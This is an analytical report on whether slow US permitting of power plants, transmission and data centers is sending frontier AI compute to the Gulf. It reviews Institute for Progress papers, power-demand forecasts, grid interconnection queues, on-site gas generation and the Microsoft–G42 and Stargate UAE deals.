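# Gulf data-center deals as evidence that slow US permitting sends frontier AI abroad

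## The argument and who makes it

Proponents argue that slow government approval of power plants, transmission lines and data centers in the United States is pushing AI companies to build their most powerful computing sites abroad, above all in the Gulf states. They say sites there would be easier to steal from and harder for Washington to oversee, so the United States should speed up its approvals.

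The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made this argument in a series of papers since 2024. One of its examples is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, in 2024. Other think tanks, a leading AI developer and several journalists have made versions of the same argument, though they disagree about what causes the problem and how to fix it.

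### Why frontier AI needs gigawatts

*Compute* means the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. *Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time, which need the largest data centers to train. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 megawatts (MW), roughly the consumption of 25,000 American households. By 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single supercomputer for 2028 that would draw as much as 5 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta give these figures in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, published by the Institute for Progress in October 2024. Power needs have risen because the computation that goes into the largest models has long grown about fivefold a year.

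A company can train a larger model without a proportionally larger data center by running its chips longer and more efficiently, but only up to a point. GPT-4 took about 70 times the computation of GPT-3, yet OpenAI trained it on a cluster (a group of linked computers working on one task) only six times as fast. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips worked at 33% of their peak speed instead of 20%. The Institute for Progress calculated that perfect use of the chips would let a cluster do a further 2.5 times as much computation. Longer runs would add a factor of 4.4 at most, because beyond about 14 months a developer does better to start later with improved chips and software. Together these gains are elevenfold, which fivefold annual growth in training computation would use up in 18 months. After that, clusters have to grow, and the institute projects that they will reach around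 a million chips and 5 GW by 2030.

Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and *inference* is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Training needs tens of thousands of chips working together. Inference needs only tens, can use older chips, and works better close to the customer because distance adds delay. The chips in a training cluster must exchange data with one another very fast, but they don't serve customers directly. Training produces a set of numbers, the *model weights*, which the company can copy to data centers elsewhere. So a training site can go wherever there is land, power, hardware and people who know how to run it.

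The price of electricity matters little in choosing where to build an AI data center. In its early 2025 paper *A Policy Playbook for 5 GW Clusters in 5 Years*, the Institute for Progress put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Power for that chip costs about $550 a year. On those figures, leaving a chip idle for one month wastes about $940 of the investment, more than a year and a half of its electricity bills. Companies should therefore care much more about getting power quickly than cheaply, which is why the argument about slow permits is worth taking seriously.

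The balance between training and inference may have changed since 2024. The International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has shifted decisively toward inference, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), but a 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear. If the agency is right, more of the new foreign data centers may be there simply to serve people nearby.

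### The Institute for Progress and its evidence

The series has an overview and three parts. The overview, the Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (June 2024), sets three goals: build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, bring on new energy technologies to power it, and develop the security technology to protect it. It mentions Saudi and Emirati sovereign wealth funds investing in data centers as an example of other countries buying their way into the industry. The first part, by Brian Potter, covers data center engineering.

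The claim that firms are looking abroad comes in the second part, Fist and Datta's paper of October 2024. The Institute for Progress offered three pieces of evidence for it:

- In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, to build AI data centers in the region.
- In September 2024 BlackRock, the asset manager, was preparing a $30 billion fund with an Emirati sovereign wealth fund to pay for the power and infrastructure that AI needs.
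- In the same month Scala, a US-owned data-center company, pitched a 5 GW campus in Brazil for AI work that the American power supply could not support. (The headline of the news story behind this item gives "up to 4.7GW".)

This is thin evidence that firms are leaving. Scala's pitch was a seller's offer, and the institute names no AI company that took it up. Abu Dhabi's money in the BlackRock fund can pay for a data center in Texas as easily as for one in the Gulf. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported in late 2024 that the alliance behind the fund planned sites both in the United States and overseas. Of the items on the list, only the one about Microsoft and G42 involved an American technology company that had put its own money into the Gulf.

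The institute was also careful about the cause. It said firms were looking abroad because of "power constraints in the United States", and permitting (the government approvals, including environmental review, that a developer needs before building) is only one of those constraints. The same paper lists slow growth in generation, long waits to connect to the grid, and transformers that take one to two years to arrive. It attributes much of the ten years that an average new transmission line takes to permitting, but it lists "ease of permitting" as an advantage of gas-fired plants, the quickest large source of power.

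In the third part, the Institute for Progress further widens the list of obstacles, putting permitting alongside sold-out turbine makers, a thin nuclear supply chain and investors reluctant to back unproven technology. It also gives two attractions of the Gulf that US permitting reform could not remove: cheap fossil fuels, and trillion-dollar sovereign wealth funds willing to pay the upfront costs of construction.

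Datta put more emphasis on permitting when he presented the work to AI security researchers and policy people. Datta (2025), in *Compute in America*, singled out permitting and the lawsuits that follow it as a problem without a good solution. He said timelines are long because agencies, from federal to local, spend years making sure their approvals can withstand lawsuits. His example was the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which entered the regulatory process in 2014 and won its first approvals in 2019 and 2020. Litigation delayed the builders, and they did not finish until 2024.

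### The argument step by step

Put together from these sources, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's demand for power will outgrow what the United States can supply.
2. Slow permitting is a main cause of the shortfall.
3. Firms therefore move frontier compute abroad, as the Gulf deals show.
4. Compute in the Gulf is less secure and harder for the United States to govern.

So the United States should speed up permitting.

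This version of the argument is tidier than any that a single advocate has published, and the institute's own wording only partly supports the premise about permitting. But it shows where the argument could fail. If power is short because companies must wait several years for gas turbines, faster permits would not shorten the wait. And if companies are building in the Gulf in addition to everything they can manage at home, the Gulf projects have not displaced any US ones.

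That second possibility requires using *offshoring* strictly, to mean building abroad a data center that would otherwise have been built in the United States. A foreign site that adds to American building is not offshoring, however large it is. The announcement of a deal cannot show whether it is offshoring, because that depends on what the company would have done with the same chips and money if American approvals had been quick. If it would have done much the same, faster permitting might still be good policy, but the Gulf deals would not be a reason for it.

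### Special Compute Zones

In the third part of the series, the Institute for Progress asks the federal government to set up *Special Compute Zones*, regions where companies could quickly build training clusters of at least 5 GW each, eventually totaling tens or hundreds of gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In exchange, companies would commit to defending their data centers against the most sophisticated attackers, including state-backed Chinese hackers.

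The institute links energy access to security because of a market failure. Security at that level takes time and money, and a company that invests in it falls behind rivals that do not, so all of them invest too little. Fast access to energy is the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies, and the institute wants to make it conditional on the security that competition discourages.

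Zones could be sited beside existing nuclear plants, at coal plants due to close (which already have heavy grid connections), over promising geothermal rock, or on federal land. Local governments have little control over federal land, but an energy project there automatically triggers review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. The institute therefore wants *categorical exclusions*, which spare whole classes of low-impact activity the longer forms of NEPA review. Much of the package, though, deals with equipment and finance. The institute wants the president to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put national defense orders first, to move data centers' turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' order books. The act would also supply loans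 with lighter environmental procedure.

President Biden had already opened federal land to AI data centers by executive order in January 2025. The institute criticized the order for lacking a full plan to speed up permits or address the turbine shortage, requiring clean energy, and setting security requirements that were too weak. It asked the Trump administration to issue a new order.

### Other advocates

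Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the argument earlier and more bluntly. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of an essay series he published in June 2024, he called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made". "We're going to drive the AGI datacenters to the Middle East," he warned, referring to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He blamed permitting, NEPA, and the regulation of utilities and transmission lines. He also blamed climate commitments, including the voluntary ones of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which permitting reform would not change. He proposed burning natural gas or, failing that, deregulating broadly enough for other energy sources to grow. His evidence of an actual move abroad was hearsay, such as a rumored 1 GW cluster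 in Kuwait. He objected to building in autocracies but would have accepted sites in close democratic allies.

Transformer put more of the blame on regulation than the institute had, opening its article with "energy constraints and burdensome regulations". Its examples were that regulators had just blocked an Amazon deal for power from a nuclear plant and that Meta had reportedly abandoned a site after the discovery of a rare bee. It also listed more deals than the institute had. Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to data centers in Saudi Arabia, Equinix had opened its fourth site in the UAE, and Google had announced a partnership with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Some of these may well serve customers in the region, in which case they would not be offshoring.

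The article's most telling example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who reportedly discussed building data centers with the UAE and turned to American sites only when officials in Washington objected. That looks like a real choice between the two countries, and political pressure seems to have decided it without any change in permitting. The article suggested that the United States share compute with Gulf states subject to security conditions, which is a different remedy from faster permits at home.

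RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military, was more tentative in early 2025. It warned that American companies "may be compelled to relocate AI infrastructure abroad" if the country failed to find enough power. It suggested simpler permitting and more efficient chips as possible remedies, and called for more research.

Anthropic, which trains frontier models and would be among the first to benefit from quicker power, published *Build AI in America* in July 2025. It asked whether America would "offshore the requisite infrastructure" and answered that this was avoidable. Anthropic gave permits a larger and more precise role than the institute did. A gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, and most approvals must come before construction starts, so a site meant to run in 2028 needs them by 2026. Many of the processes take at least that long on average.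 Anthropic counted zoning, environmental permits, transmission approvals and grid connections as regulatory barriers, and listed shortages of electricians and grid equipment as further problems. It compared the US with a rival, China, where construction permits typically take three to six months.

These advocates are less independent of one another than they appear. Fist and Konstantin Pilz, who went on to lead RAND's study of AI's power needs, were both main sources for the Transformer article, and Anthropic cited both RAND's study and the institute's paper. They also disagree about the size of the problem. For the largest training site in 2028, Aschenbrenner projected 10 GW, Anthropic 5 GW, and RAND up to 1 GW, rising to 8 GW by 2030. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes the passage containing RAND's figures.

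By 2026, writers making the argument had become more cautious about permits and more concerned with politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the American lead in compute fragile and listed grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints, but acknowledged that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. Brookings, writing after President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 for frontier data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, treated the effect of domestic constraints as an open question and permitting as one constraint among several. It preferred to ask which kinds of computing can safely go to which countries, and on what terms. In September 2026, the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* still described Silicon Valley as exploring offshoring, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing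 for the business.

Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, also warns that companies may build abroad, but he attributes this to growing opposition from voters of both parties rather than slow permitting, and he names Latin America rather than the Gulf as the possible destination. Faster permitting is a poor remedy for that problem, because if the people who live next to a site do not want it, processing the application faster mostly means overruling them sooner.

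## Whether the United States builds too slowly, and whether permitting is why

The first premise of the argument, that AI will need more power than the United States can supply, rests largely on a forecast the Institute for Progress published in October 2024. The institute compared five estimates of how much AI data centers would add to world power demand with a US government projection that American electricity generation would grow by 30 GW by 2030. It concluded that, on current trends, most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad.

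### The forecast

The institute made the two highest estimates itself by counting chips. It assumed that manufacturers produced 4.8 million AI chips in 2023, that output would grow 50% a year, and that owners would retire a quarter of their chips each year. Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws, then adding 30% for cooling and other overheads, gives 130 GW of growth. If data centers cut those overheads to 5% by 2030, growth falls to 105 GW. Two more estimates use figures from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centers. The lowest comes from Goldman Sachs, which worked mainly from forecasts of server shipments and expected the equipment to become steadily more efficient.

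| Estimate | Period | Growth in world AI power demand | Compared with 30 GW | Part that 30 GW would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 2024–2030 | 130 GW | 433% | 23% |
| Chip production, lower overheads | 2024–2030 | 105 GW | 350% | 29% |
| SemiAnalysis | 2024–2028 | 90 GW | 300% | 33% |
| SemiAnalysis, lower overheads | 2024–2028 | 78 GW | 260% | 38% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2024–2030 | 20 GW | 67% | all of it |

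The institute gives the range as 60% to 330%. The lower figure is about right, but the upper one should be 433%. (130 is 333% *more* than 30, which may explain the error.) The error understates the institute's case, and so does the treatment of the SemiAnalysis estimates, which stop in 2028. The institute expects American generation to grow by about 5 GW a year, so only 20 GW would be added by then. The two SemiAnalysis estimates are 390% and 450% of that amount.

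Whether most of the growth has to go abroad depends on which estimate is right. If AI got all 30 GW of new American capacity, the United States could host at least half of the growth as long as world demand rose by no more than 60 GW. Goldman's estimate of 20 GW is well below that limit, but the other four estimates exceed it. In practice, electric cars and new factories will also take some of the 30 GW.

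Comparing world demand with US supply is also a strict test, since nobody expected the United States to host everything. If it hosted three-quarters of the growth, it would need between 15 GW and 98 GW, and even then only Goldman's estimate would fit within US supply.

### What has happened since

Demand has already reached, or nearly reached, the level Goldman expected by 2030. The research group Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. That is about 20 GW more than the institute's 2024 total of around 10 GW, and Goldman expected 20 GW of growth by 2030. Part of the increase comes from a difference in method, because Epoch AI counts every chip at its maximum rated power, whereas the institute assumed 80% of the maximum. Applying the 80% assumption to Epoch AI's total still leaves 14 GW of growth, with five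 years to go.

Estimates for the United States are less reliable. Huq (2025), writing for S&P Global, reported an August 2025 study that put American AI demand at 5 GW, possibly rising above 50 GW by 2030. The 5 GW figure is hard to reconcile with a world total of 30 GW four months later, given how much of the world's AI computing is American. But growth of 45 GW would be one and a half times the 30 GW the institute allowed for.

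American supply has grown faster than the 30 GW might suggest, though the units make comparison difficult. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a blog post and not a strong source, puts new US generation and storage in 2025 at 53 GW. That is maximum output, which solar panels and batteries deliver only some of the time. PJM, the biggest American grid operator, counts solar at 13% of its maximum output and gas at 78% when it plans for peak demand, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On that basis, the record 30 GW of solar that developers installed in 2024 adds about 4 GW of dependable capacity. CSIS finds that dependable capacity nationwide has stagnated since 2010.

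So the institute was broadly right that demand would outgrow the grid, but the evidence so far gives less support to its conclusion about location. In 2025 the United States still had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). This evidence is early, because companies had planned most of those sites before the forecast came out.

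Newer projects also suggest that the United States builds quickly. The power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which also projects that the seven US sites of OpenAI's Stargate program will exceed 9 GW by 2029. In April 2026 only 0.3 GW of that was running, at Abilene, Texas. By September OpenAI was about to start up a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros 2026, SemiAnalysis). By contrast, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. The gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier.

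The institute forecast only what would happen if trends continued, and it recommended generating power at the data centers to avoid that outcome. Companies have since done this on a very large scale.

### How American speed compares

A country can have enough power in total and still lose projects to one that supplies it sooner. To measure what that delay costs, Phillips-Robins and his coauthors built a financial model of the same 100 MW data center, filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they estimated construction costs, taxes, electricity prices and *time to power*, the wait until a site has electricity to run its chips. They added up costs and income over twelve years, plus a final value for the business, discounting later years at about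 6%.

The UAE was fastest, at 22 months from project approval to first operation. The United States took 24 months, the United Kingdom 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. An American site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and each year of delay lowers that value by about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less ($441 million), as would losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million).

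The UAE ranks first in overall value and the United States second. One more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. This is the best evidence that delay could push data centers abroad, but three of those four countries are democracies outside the Gulf.

The baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat in separate scenarios. In a short war, they assume that building in the UAE takes six months longer, that construction costs other than computing equipment rise 10%, and that war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. A UAE site then becomes worth 1.7% less than an American one. In a long war, they assume a delay of a year, a 20% rise in those construction costs and annual insurance of 1%, which drops the UAE to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States. They stress that good data on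 the war's effects are scarce.

Before the war, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than an American one, a small lead that speed only partly explains. In the study's model, a three-month delay costs an American site $178 million, or 1.8% of its value, so building two months faster can account for no more than about half of the UAE's lead. Lower costs or taxes must make up the rest. According to the study, the United States would overtake the UAE if it built nine months faster than it does now, or seven months faster than the UAE does. Matching the UAE's timeline would probably leave it second.

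Even the two-month difference depends on judgment calls. For the American figure, the researchers started with 20 projects in Epoch AI's database. Those that relied mainly on their own power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects and the wait for the grid is growing, then averaged the two. Without the adjustment, the average would have been 19 months, which is shorter than their estimate for the UAE. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines for other countries.

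A more serious limitation for the permitting argument is that the model leaves out land permitting and planning before construction, because companies rarely publish those dates. Its timelines usually start when a company announces a project, and companies tend to do that once they have a permit. If one country took three years over those early approvals and another took three months, the model could rank them equal. It also describes a 100 MW site, which is too small to train a frontier model. The countries might rank differently for larger sites, which need more power in one place.

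### What causes the delays

The longest waits are to connect to the electricity grid. Anyone who wants to connect a power plant joins an *interconnection queue*. The grid operator simulates how the plant would change power flows at peak demand, works out what upgrades the grid needs, and sends the developer a cost estimate. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), this takes so long because operators handle requests in order of arrival and charge very little for them, so developers file speculative ones, sometimes for the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72% of requests since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

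Data centers wait in a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, developers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centers to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Nationally, large users have requested connections for nine times the demand that the consultancy McKinsey's *Powering AI* projects from new data centers by 2030.

Whether the grid-connection queue counts as permitting depends partly on the definition. Regulators approved the queue's rules, and Anthropic counts it as a regulatory barrier. But environmental review is a separate process, and speeding it up would not change the queue. The proposed remedies are higher deposits, auctions for places in the queue, and the Texas practice of connecting a plant before grid upgrades are finished and cutting its output when lines are full. Texas connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere.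 Other grids offer a similar option, but few plants take it because they would lose the payments they get for guaranteeing that they will be available at peak times.

Getting approval also takes up less than half of the wait. In 2024, a new power project of more than 20 MW typically spent 30 months getting its connection request approved and another 35 months getting into operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The second stage took 11 months for projects completed in 2007.

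The case that permitting slows construction is strongest for transmission lines. The institute cites a line from Kansas to Indiana that needs the consent of 1,700 landowners, many of whom were still refusing a decade after the developer proposed it. The United States built an average of 2,000 miles of new lines a year from 2012 to 2016, and 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021. Power plant developers name transmission construction as the top cause of delay. Faster approvals would help, but a line that takes ten years to build would be finished too late for a data center due in two years.

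Equipment shortages also slow construction, and permits have little to do with them. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local users, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, blames this hardware for delays or cancellations affecting nearly half the data-center capacity planned for 2026. SemiAnalysis disputes that figure. New customers for turbines can't get delivery until after 2030, and buyers pay a premium for other customers' places in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues also expect the country to be short 288,000 construction workers in 2027.

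Permitting is therefore one important cause among several, and its effect varies widely by state. OpenAI's Abilene project got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. In Indiana, Amazon pursued construction and air-quality permits at the same time and had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, projects wait up to seven years for power. CSIS found that developers who don't need to be near Virginia's customers and fiber networks, especially those building for training, respond by moving to other states. Louisiana and Mississippi had no data-center capacity until recently and have attracted multi-gigawatt projects. A company facing delays in Virginia has many other US locations to consider before Abu Dhabi.

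### Generating power on site

A second way around the queue is *behind-the-meter* power, which companies generate at the data center itself, usually with gas turbines or large gas engines. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of turbines and later planned to keep them as backup. On-site equipment takes one to two years to get, but using it can bring a data center into operation a year or more sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's without behind-the-meter power.

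The power costs more, but AI companies can afford it. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for a 1 GW data center costs about $5 billion, and that selling AI services on that gigawatt brings in up to $100 billion a year. At the upper figure, revenue would match the cost of the plant in under three weeks. They expect about 3 GW of American data-center capacity to run on such power by the end of 2026, and they count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI sites, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, and the ordered equipment is not yet a working plant, but the orders are two and a half times the growth in generation that the institute's forecast allowed for.

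On-site gas plants face permitting of their own. Under federal rules, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally needs a full review, which can add years. A plant with good emission controls reaches that threshold at around 259 MW. Some places have much lower thresholds because their air is already dirty. In Dallas and Houston, the threshold is 25 tons. States issue most of the permits, and xAI took advantage of this for its second Memphis site. It put the data center in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court.

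Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico meant for OpenAI, shows how badly this can go. The developer split its power supply into two plants and asked for emissions limits just under 250 tons for each, including one of 248.90. The state's environment department refused limits so close to 250, and the developer lowered them to 245. After about 7,155 public comments, and with a hearing possible, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. The New Mexico Supreme Court still halted the new permit process in August, and in September it refused to lift the halt. The pipeline company has also delayed the opening of the gas pipeline from August 2026 to February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect gas in April or May.

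Off-grid power also has engineering limits. The power draw of chips training a model can swing by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbines and can push them into a range where they pollute more. An off-grid plant must absorb those swings itself, with batteries or heavy spinning machines. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought off-grid power worked well for hundreds of megawatts but would struggle at gigawatt scale. The Shackelford campus, with more than 500 gas engines, will be an early test of their prediction.

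### How tightly power limits AI

In a paper funded by OpenAI, CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. It argues that the country has practically no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region. It says the big cloud companies cannot get enough power even for the chips they own. It also warned in 2025 that a gas plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030 because of the turbine backlog, although a plant can take as little as a year to build.

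Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. This is plausible, because electricity is such a small part of an AI data center's costs that its owner can outbid almost anyone and put up with inefficient equipment. Orders have also spread well beyond the big turbine makers, and 22 manufacturers now have large orders for off-grid data-center power, up from 12 a year earlier.

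A Duke University study contradicts the claim about spare capacity. Grids have to meet the year's highest demand, so they have power left over the rest of the time. According to CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, the study found that about 100 GW of new data centers could connect without new plants or lines if they gave up 0.5% of their yearly electricity. They would cut their use by an average of a quarter, for about two hours at a time, in fewer than 200 hours a year. The article's author runs a company that sells software for doing this, and data centers have traditionally promised their customers nearly uninterrupted service. CSIS's claim holds for the peak hours but not for the rest of the year. How much capacity is available therefore depends on whether AI companies will accept brief cuts, and many probably should, given what a year's delay costs them.

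The insurer Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* also finds that planned American generation looks sufficient in theory, though data centers may absorb nearly half of it. The evidence since 2024 is consistent with a constraint that raises the cost of building and determines which state gets the data center, but the largest American sites have so far kept growing. That could change if the grid runs out of spare power in 2028, as Holbrook and colleagues expect.

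### Changes to permitting since 2025

President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025. In July he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to speed up their reviews of large data centers and to make federal land available for them. In December the House passed the SPEED Act, which would narrow environmental reviews under NEPA and limit lawsuits over them.

These measures deal with federal permitting, but a data center on private land may need few federal approvals. States issue most air permits and have most of the authority over power plants and retail electricity. The Abilene site was already receiving chips in June 2025, before the July order.

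Changes to grid rules could matter more. On December 18, 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, ordered PJM to let data centers locate beside power plants, which could spare them the wait for new transmission lines. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* calls this a win for companies restarting closed nuclear reactors to supply AI data centers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also told FERC to propose by April 2026 national rules for connecting very large power users, an exceptionally short deadline for the agency. Companies and consumer advocates disagreed over who should get priority and who should pay.

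Some rules have become stricter. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that federal emission standards apply to portable turbines as well as permanent ones, except for the smallest. It also required large new turbines that run constantly to have advanced pollution controls from the start. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. Georgia and Oklahoma are among the states where developers have gone to avoid delays elsewhere.

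## What brought the Gulf deals about

The Gulf deals are the main evidence for the argument's third premise, that American delays are sending frontier compute abroad. A deal counts as evidence only if it is more likely to happen when US permitting is slow than when it is fast, and if the foreign site replaces an American one.

An invented example shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose a company would sign a particular Gulf deal with 90% probability if American permitting were slow, and 80% if it were fast. Someone who thinks slow and fast permitting equally likely should raise their belief in slow permitting from 50% to only 53% when they learn of the deal (0.45 ÷ 0.85). Faster permits would have prevented only one of every nine such deals signed under slow permitting. If the probability of signing under fast permitting were 30% instead, the belief would rise to 75%. An assessment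 of each deal should therefore estimate how likely the company would have been to sign it if it had no trouble building at home.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft said the two companies would sell cloud and AI services across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, with new data centers close to customers there. The $1.5 billion paid for shares rather than a data center, and the deal also brought Microsoft a large customer.

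The Institute for Progress claims that power constraints lay behind this deal, but the only source it cites for the deal is Microsoft's announcement, which doesn't mention American electricity or permits. The word "energy" appears there once, in a list of industries that G42 serves. A company might not advertise its power problems in a press release, so the omission is only weak evidence against the claim, but the institute needed another source to support it.

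Executives told four researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024 that G42 had wanted a partnership with Microsoft, not an investment, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. Executives at both companies said Microsoft's leaders decided to invest after seeing G42's plan for a 1 GW geothermal-powered data center in Kenya. Many governments in poorer countries want clouds that keep their data at home, and Microsoft hoped to supply them before Chinese companies did.

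G42 was building three data centers in the UAE for Microsoft, two of 30 MW and one of 100 MW, to run finished models for customers. Some of this work has to be done in the country because Emirati law generally forbids companies to store or process health data abroad. G42's health company had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project. Faster permits in Virginia would not have let Microsoft do work on such data there.

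The US government had its own reason to like the deal. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that in June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker that Washington had blacklisted. This explains Washington's support better than Microsoft's interest, but Microsoft negotiated the terms in close consultation with both governments and needed American permission to ship the chips.

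Microsoft's spending has since grown well beyond the original stake. In November 2025 Microsoft put its total for the UAE at $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029:

| | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | – |
| Data centers and other capital spending | more than $4.6 billion | more than $5.5 billion |
| Operating costs and cost of goods sold | more than $1.2 billion | almost $2.4 billion |

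Microsoft's capital spending on its Emirati sites comes to about $10 billion over seven years, or roughly $1.4 billion a year. CSIS reported that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI in 2025. By comparison, the Emirati sites look like a regional branch of Microsoft's business.

Microsoft also says it has difficulty keeping up with demand in the UAE. By its own count, 59.4% of people there use generative AI, the highest share in the world. Microsoft has an interest in describing its market this way, but strong local demand is consistent with the small size and the purpose of its sites. This deal would probably have gone ahead under almost any American permitting system.

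### The UAE–US AI Campus

The campus in Abu Dhabi looks much more like offshoring, because of its size and who will use it. On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The first 1 GW, called Stargate UAE, has OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and a reported cost of $30 billion.

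The US and UAE governments presented the campus as a place to serve customers in the region. Nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The governments reserved the compute for big American cloud companies and other approved providers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models.

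Regional demand may not fully explain the deals, though. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the site's user and G42 as the likely owner of its chips. It projects that the site, at its full gigawatt, will have computing power equal to about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is many times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so the site could train frontier models as well as run them.

Abu Dhabi wanted a data-center project of this size well before Trump's visit. In late 2024, G42's executives told CSIS researchers that they thought they could build around 5 GW in the UAE, with or without Microsoft, and that most of it would run finished models rather than train new ones. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had been arguing publicly that the world would need 300 to 500 GW of data centers and that AI would become a utility like electricity. For the Emirati government, building data centers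 is industrial policy, part of its search for an economy to follow oil. It had the money and the motive to pursue a deal like this however quickly Americans could build at home.

America's difficulty with building made G42's sales pitch more appealing to American partners. One of the company's executives told CSIS that fast, cheap construction could be its lasting advantage over competitors, at a time when the United States and others were struggling to build.

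As part of the deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* reported that the UAE expanded this commitment in July 2026, promising to match its own AI construction with investment in American AI infrastructure. If the UAE keeps that promise, building the campus will also bring investment to American data centers.

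The promise is weaker evidence against offshoring than it appears. Advocates of faster permits assume that American developers lack electricity, and money cannot connect a Texas site to the grid any sooner. Some of the investment would also have come without the campus. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of the first four investors in OpenAI's American Stargate program in January 2025, four months before the two presidents announced the Abu Dhabi project.

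Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's American Stargate sites will have more than nine times the capacity of Stargate UAE by 2029, so OpenAI is clearly not moving its computing to Abu Dhabi. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have built even more capacity in the United States if it could have gotten the power.

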